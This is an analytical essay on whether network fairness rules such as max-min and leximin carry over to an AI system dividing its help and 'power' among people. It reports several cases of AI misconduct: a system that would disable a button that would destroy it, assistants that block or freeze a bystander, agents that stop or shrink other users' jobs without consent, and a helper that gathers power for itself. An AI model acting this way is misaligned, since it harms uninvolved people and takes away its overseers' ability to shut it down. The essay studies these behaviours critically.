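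Heitzig and Potham's analysis also suggests that the system would usually let a person pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because the person would permanently lose its help. They call for thorough, independent red-teaming, in which outsiders look for ways the approach could fail. They mention the risk that a convenient but inaccurate model of the world could make an AI system's actions look more empowering than they are.

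### Helping one person at another's expense

The experiment in Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper has only one human, and they did not study how people affect one another's power. The human stands behind a locked door in a small grid, and the AI system isn't told where the human wants to go. In all five training runs, the system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Adding a second person can change the results. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained assistants to increase the power of one person, the user, while another, the bystander, moved around the same grid. To measure power, they mainly used empowerment, an older measure of how much a person's actions determine where they end up. The assistant did not know either person's goal. The two people were not competing, since both could reach the same target and each got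 a separate reward for doing so.

In one grid, the assistant pushed a box that blocked the bystander's way out of a hallway, though it could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside instead. Yang and colleagues tried four example grids that gave the assistant different abilities, and four ways of measuring the user's power or choice. The bystander lost power in every combination. In the grid where the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, it did so more and more often during training.

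The assistant reduced the bystander's power in 106 of 110 versions of the hallway grid, which differed in the positions of the key and the target. In the other four, the target was in the hallway and kept the assistant from pushing the box into place.

When Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment, it increased the bystander's power in 52% of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell significantly. Empowerment is a logarithmic measure of power, so this sum roughly corresponds to a ξ close to 0. Counting the bystander removed most of the harm even without any priority for the less powerful, so the main problem in this experiment was leaving the bystander out of the objective.

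A strong priority for the least powerful would not always protect the bystander. The user in the example grids started trapped in a corner, with very little power. If the assistant could free the user only by blocking the hallway, leximin would favour doing so as long as the bystander still ended up with more power than the user had in the corner.

The evidence comes from very small worlds with two simulated people. Yang and colleagues designed the example layouts by hand and say that the harm does not occur in every layout, because the assistant needs something like a narrow passage to block. They did not vary the strength of priority between the two people, and Heitzig and Potham's experiment could not, so the figures for different values of ξ come from the formula alone. Yang and colleagues also doubt that their combined objective would scale to many bystanders, because the assistant would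 have to know which actions each one could take.

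## Does what holds for bandwidth hold for human power?

Heitzig and Potham's formula has the same form as alpha-fairness, but the network results also depend on the properties of what is being divided. Data rates are divisible, easy to measure and quick to change, while human power has these properties only in part. Nobody seems to have run an AI system that divides its help among real people by leximin, so the evidence is uneven and some of what follows is arithmetic on invented examples.

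### Separate limits or one shared pool

On wired networks, max-min fairness lets a fast flow keep capacity that a slow one couldn't use, while on a shared radio channel it limits all stations to the same rate. Dividing an AI system's effort among people can resemble either case.

Suppose an AI system has 10 hours to help ten people, and each person gains one attainable goal per hour of help. The tenth person, though, can gain at most half a goal, perhaps because of an illness. (Heitzig and Potham's measure counts a goal that someone would attain about 71% of the time as half a goal.) Leximin gives the tenth person half an hour and divides the other 9.5 hours among the other nine.

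If the tenth person has no such ceiling but gains only 0.1 goals per hour, leximin keeps moving hours to that person until all ten are level, because any hour can go to anyone.

| Situation and rule | Each of the nine | Tenth person | Total goals | Tenth person's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 0.5, leximin | 1.06 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 goals per hour, leximin | 0.53 | 0.53 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
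| 0.1 goals per hour, equal hours | 1 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 1 |

With the ceiling, fairness doesn't reduce the total number of goals, since 10 is the most that 10 hours can produce, but it reduces the total by 47% when the rate of gain is low.

A softer rule may give the tenth person nothing. Suppose everyone starts with one attainable goal (0 bits) and the system uses Heitzig and Potham's formula with a ξ of 1. A small gain for a person with x goals then counts in proportion to 1/x². If the other nine share all 10 hours, each reaches 2.11 goals. Another hour for one of them then counts 1/2.11², or about 0.22, while an hour for the tenth person counts 0.1. The tenth person gets some help only if ξ is above about 2.1.

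In practice, AI help has both kinds of limit. Users share a pool of computing capacity, and Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company caps each organization's use partly to manage capacity. But people also differ in what they can do with the help. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) argues that equal access to AI agents can still bring very unequal benefits, because the skills and knowledge needed to turn an agent's output into something valuable are unevenly spread. The radio channel therefore seems the closer model, with some personal ceilings added. Nobody appears to have measured how much an hour of AI help adds to different people's power, so it is unclear whether a ratio of ten to one is typical or extreme.

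### Thresholds

The loss bounds and many of the existence results for networks assume a convex feasible set, but the benefit of help often comes in steps. If Ann and Ben each need 10 hours of help to get a licence and the AI system has 10 hours in total, splitting the hours gets neither of them a licence. Like the earlier scholarship example, this problem has no max-min fair solution.

A lottery is less attractive for sharing human power than for sharing bandwidth. A flow with a 50% chance of 10 units gets 5 on average, but in Heitzig and Potham's measure a 50% chance of the licence counts as only a quarter of a goal. Tossing a coin between Ann and Ben therefore adds half a goal in total, while giving the licence to one of them for certain adds a whole goal.

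Smooth but uneven returns can make a fair split lose more than the limits for convex sets allow. In the earlier example of 10 units of money, each worth one bit, an equal split loses no bits but 94% of the goals, whereas two people with equal maximums could lose at most 11% if the set were convex. A fair split still exists, because Radunović and Le Boudec's theorem allows for any continuous, increasing conversion from bits to goals. Jumps in returns can break those limits and also remove the fair split itself.

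Thresholds already matter when AI agents share resources. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had agents divide a token budget among jobs that together needed more than the budget. Some jobs had two stages, and the second was worth nothing unless the first was finished. Larger teams scored lower, and the drop was most strongly associated with tokens used on jobs that never finished. In one variant, the researchers warned a lead agent that splitting the budget evenly helps nobody if no job gets finished.

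### Is there a common unit?

Routers count bits, and a bit is the same for every flow. Researchers also measure human power in bits, but those bits can stand for different things. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives an example with a person who has three moves and a board of seven switches. On each move, the person can flip one switch or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment, the older measure of power. But the person cares about four goals, and the switches affect none of them. If an assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any of the four goals, empowerment falls to 3.7 bits, so an assistant that maximized empowerment would leave the person with the switches instead.

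The same study simulated 1,000 random worlds, each with 50 possible situations, and compared three scores. The first was empowerment, and the second was goal revelation, or how much an observer could learn about someone's goal by watching what happens. The third was a guaranteed minimum for goal revelation, which rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power. The same situation scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of the worlds, and on both goal revelation and its guaranteed minimum in 41.8%.

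This disagreement is milder than it sounds, because random picks among 50 situations would agree only 2% of the time. The situation with the highest guaranteed minimum also ranked, on average, above about 96% of the others on goal revelation. But the simulation favoured agreement, since every outcome was something the person might want. Adding switches like those on the board could remove the agreement entirely.

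Even within one measure, the result depends on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a poor or manipulated list can distort the measure, because it may split some goals into many more variants than others. For example, a list might include "get to work" once or ten times, once for each route. If a commuter can use every route, listing all ten raises their measured power from 0 to 3.3 bits, though nothing in their life has changed. Heitzig and Potham suggest making every possible state of the world a goal. The score would then depend on how finely the AI system's model distinguishes states.

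Leximin uses only the order of people's power levels, so it makes the same choices whether the system measures power in goals or in bits. Under softer rules with a fixed alpha, switching between those units changes the result. But leximin still has to identify who has the least power, and a biased list of goals can make the wrong person look worst off.

### Control over shared outcomes

When two flows share a link, each takes up capacity but leaves the other's data intact. People often want control over the same outcome, so one person's success can directly undo another's.

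Suppose Ann and Ben share a room with a heater that has two settings, and either of them might want either setting. If Ann controls the heater, she can always get the setting she wants, so she has 2 effective goals. Ben gets the setting he wants half of the time, so each of his two goals counts as a quarter (one half squared) and he has 0.5 effective goals. If they toss a coin for control each time, each gets the setting they want three quarters of the time and has about 1.1 effective goals. Leximin ranks the coin toss higher, although it lowers the total from 2.5 to 2.25. The closest network equivalent is a pair of radio transmitters that interfere with each other.

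Experiments suggest that helping one person often reduces another's control. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested assistants in 400 randomly generated grid layouts, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. In 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less empowerment with a trained assistant than with one that moved at random.

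The choice of objective mattered most when the assistant was most capable. When the assistant could move any box and freeze the bystander, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% of layouts if it maximized the user's empowerment, and in 96% if it inferred the user's goal and helped with that. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because the user had no reason to go there. A rule that gave priority to the less powerful would count leaving the bystander trapped against the assistant.

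These worlds are five-by-five grids, the simulated people don't adapt to the assistant, and the researchers measured empowerment only three steps ahead. The results show that a conflict over control can easily arise, but the percentages are weak evidence of how often it does outside the grids.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a real market in which AI agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the market's four parallel versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12.

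A price difference moves money from one side to the other, but both sides can still gain from a deal, and the agents made 186 deals in the version that counted. The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a scale where 4 is balanced, against 4.05 for people with Opus. The participants were volunteers from one company, so the sizes of these effects may not generalize. An AI system that relied on complaints to find the least powerful would have missed these people, whereas a router can find a starved flow by counting packets.

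*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites other early evidence that weaker agents lose in negotiations. It lists proposed remedies, such as a basic service for everyone or credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability, but describes an easy solution as unlikely.

### Can a bad allocation be undone?

Network operators can tolerate mistakes because they recompute shares every few seconds or minutes. An AI system can also make up for a person's wasted hour the next day, but it may be unable to restore a lost skill or undo a missed deadline. Sharp and colleagues warn that initial advantages could also compound over time if access to agents is unequal. They add that people with fewer alternatives are likely to depend more on their agents, so failures and interruptions would harm them most.

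Heitzig and Potham's objective does take the future into account, so the AI system would sometimes ask for confirmation before acting. Suppose a person gives or confirms the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of a goal by 1%. By their formula, the person's capability to get the intended result is 0.891 if the system acts at once and 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking twice lowers it to 0.958, because the added delay and chances for error outweigh the benefit.

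Dependence on the system is harder to handle. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the system assume that it might break down at any step, so that it avoids making people rely on it too much. How well this works depends on the assumed chance of failure. Suppose the system can either help Ann, which gives her 16 goals while it works but only 2 if it fails because her skills have faded, or teach her, which gives her 8 either way. With ξ and the parameters for time and uncertainty all set to 1, a system that considers only a single moment will teach her only if it puts the chance of failure above one in seven. Raising ξ to 4 lowers that threshold to about 0.4%.

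Network rules like max-min fairness don't need such precautions. A flow that got too little bandwidth a minute ago is usually no harder to serve now, and a flow doesn't lose the ability to send data because other flows have been sending theirs.

### Can the AI system enlarge the pool?

Progressive filling takes the capacity of every link as given. An operator can add links, but that is a separate and much slower decision. An AI system might share out power and expand it at the same time, since Heitzig and Potham expect it to remove obstacles and open up new paths for people.

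Leximin gives the system a strong reason to do this for people who are hard to help. In the example with ten people, suppose two hours of effort could remove whatever slows the tenth person's progress, so that this person also gains a goal per hour. The remaining eight hours then give everybody 0.8 goals, up from 0.53. Leximin would justify spending up to about 4.7 hours on this improvement. If everyone got equal hours instead, the same two hours of effort would reduce the other nine from 1 goal to 0.8, and only the tenth would benefit. Similarly, in radio networks under max-min fairness, better coverage for the slowest station raises everybody's rate.

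The possibility of growth also makes leximin a less complete guide. Leximin can rank two final outcomes, but it doesn't settle how much to give the least powerful person now and how much to invest in helping that person later. Heitzig and Potham need further parameters for this, such as how much weight to give the future.

New capacity may also go unused. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between two resources, A and B, and could finish all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. In one test, the researchers gave each agent in a group a different random number instead of the same one. Total requests to A hardly changed, but the requests were better spread within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job. The groups seem to have had difficulty because agents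 with the same information tended to choose alike. Progressive filling avoids this because one procedure sets all the shares.

### Does the allocator hold power itself?

A router gains nothing by giving one flow more than another, but an AI system that helps people could become more powerful in the process. Heitzig and Potham's measure of the group's power includes only humans. In their example, a system does research and shares its findings, some of which only the system can understand and use. People's power rises, so the research scores well under the objective, even if the system's own power rises much more. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this is a problem when human power is rising too.

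*Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train agents to maximize their own power by seeking situations from which they can carry out many different skills. Researchers can use it to study empowerment in much larger worlds than most earlier work did. In Crafter, a survival game, one agent learned to build a house. Heitzig and Potham propose a different objective, and Crafter is only a game, but the result supports the prediction that gathering resources is useful for power in general. An AI system might therefore also gather resources to empower people.

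The company that runs the system also has interests. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that agents controlled by dominant internet companies would probably increase surveillance and make it harder for users to leave. Sharp and colleagues describe cloud providers, software platforms and financial institutions as gatekeepers because their rules decide which tools an agent can use. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could instead greatly reduce platforms' current power over users.

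Network operators aren't neutral either. Google, for example, chose the weights for its own services. But Google was dividing its own links among those services, so a bad choice would mostly have hurt Google itself. A company that divides AI help among the public might profit from people's dependence on it.

### Who or what gets a share?

Flows are a poor unit for fairness because anyone can open more of them, and AI agents are a poor unit for the same reason. Sharp and colleagues list the number of agents a person can run as a source of advantage separate from the agents' quality. Several limited agents can outperform one better agent if they differ enough from each other, although adding near-identical agents helps little. Giving each agent an equal share would therefore favour people who can run more agents.

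Limits on AI use don't always apply to individuals. Anthropic limits how much each organization can use its models through its API, and the limits depend partly on past use. An organization that has used the API more can move to a higher tier with a larger allowance, whereas leximin would favour whoever has least.

Heitzig and Potham count humans, which removes the incentive to create more agents. But if each person has their own agent, someone still has to combine the agents' decisions. Paliskara and colleagues studied this problem in 77 scenarios across four simulated settings, using up to five AI models and usually 20 runs per scenario. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent served every user. In another, each user had their own agent, and the agents could message one another. In a third, each user had their own agent, but the agents could not communicate directly.

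In all four settings, the users shared something scarce. Researchers shared an overnight token budget, software developers a release deadline, patients a full clinic calendar, and groups an order or a booking. The table gives the scores for the first three settings, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. When each user had their own agent, the agents could send messages.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one per user | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one per user |
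|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release deadline | Value of changes included, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Without messages, the teams sharing the token budget reached only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the fourth setting, one user in each group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the teams did.

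When the teams sharing the token budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents running on models from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a higher total sometimes came from actions that harmed those users.

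The results don't show that separate agents must do worse. With the token budget, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs strictly by value made teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. At the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. For group orders, the agent placing the order often received messages too late. Blocking the checkout until that agent had read its messages made 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46% when the runs were simply repeated.

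None of these scores measures how the worst-off user fared. The researchers also told the lead agent that giving someone nothing was a normal outcome, which is the opposite of leximin's priority. They did measure how evenly results were spread in the token-budget teams, and Opus 5 spread them more evenly than Sonnet 5 or the OpenAI models. *Worse Together* therefore provides good evidence that someone has to set priorities across users, but none about which priorities to set.

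### The case that the precedent is informative

The central network results are theorems about lists of numbers, and their proofs don't depend on what the numbers measure. If an AI system can move effort freely between people and applies leximin, it will bring everyone to the same level, however much effort it takes to help one of them. The example with ten people uses the same arithmetic as the one with ten Wi-Fi stations. Heitzig and Potham propose a formula that engineers have studied for decades, so its behaviour at different settings is already known.

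Such effects can also appear without anyone intending them, as the Wi-Fi anomaly did. No remedy for it came into wide use for more than a decade. An AI system that gave people equal chances to ask for help might produce a similar effect if some requests took far longer than others.

Bandwidth is also the easier case. Engineers could measure it, but they still had to approximate the max-min rule, argued over who counted as a user, and found that people could exploit the rule. Designers of an AI system that allocates human power should expect at least these difficulties. Most differences between power and bandwidth, such as thresholds and conflicts over control, make them worse.

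### The case that it is not

Engineers judged max-min fairness mainly by speed, delay and protection from badly behaved neighbours. Few people would object when equal airtime slows one laptop so that the others can run much faster, but that doesn't mean a person with very few choices should lose most of them because others would gain more. The engineers' preference for softer rules on radio channels is therefore weak evidence about which rule an AI system should use for people.

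Engineers' way of gathering evidence may not carry over either. They could release a rule, watch it fail, and replace it, because a bad allocation lasted minutes and a dissatisfied user could retry a download. Trying out different priorities on people's lives would be slower and could do permanent harm. Nobody could run a human equivalent of the tests with 30 Wi-Fi devices, in which researchers deliberately slowed one device to see how much the others lost.

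The encouraging results depend most on conditions that human power fails to meet. Fairness reduces efficiency only slightly in Glazner and Leshem's large random populations because the people in them are alike and their values are independent. Max-min fairness keeps the number of unfinished transfers finite because a transfer leaves once it is complete, whereas a person's need for power doesn't end. The discouraging results depend on fewer conditions. If one person gains a tenth as much from each hour of help as everyone else, leximin gives that person more than half of the hours, whether it is dividing airtime or human power.
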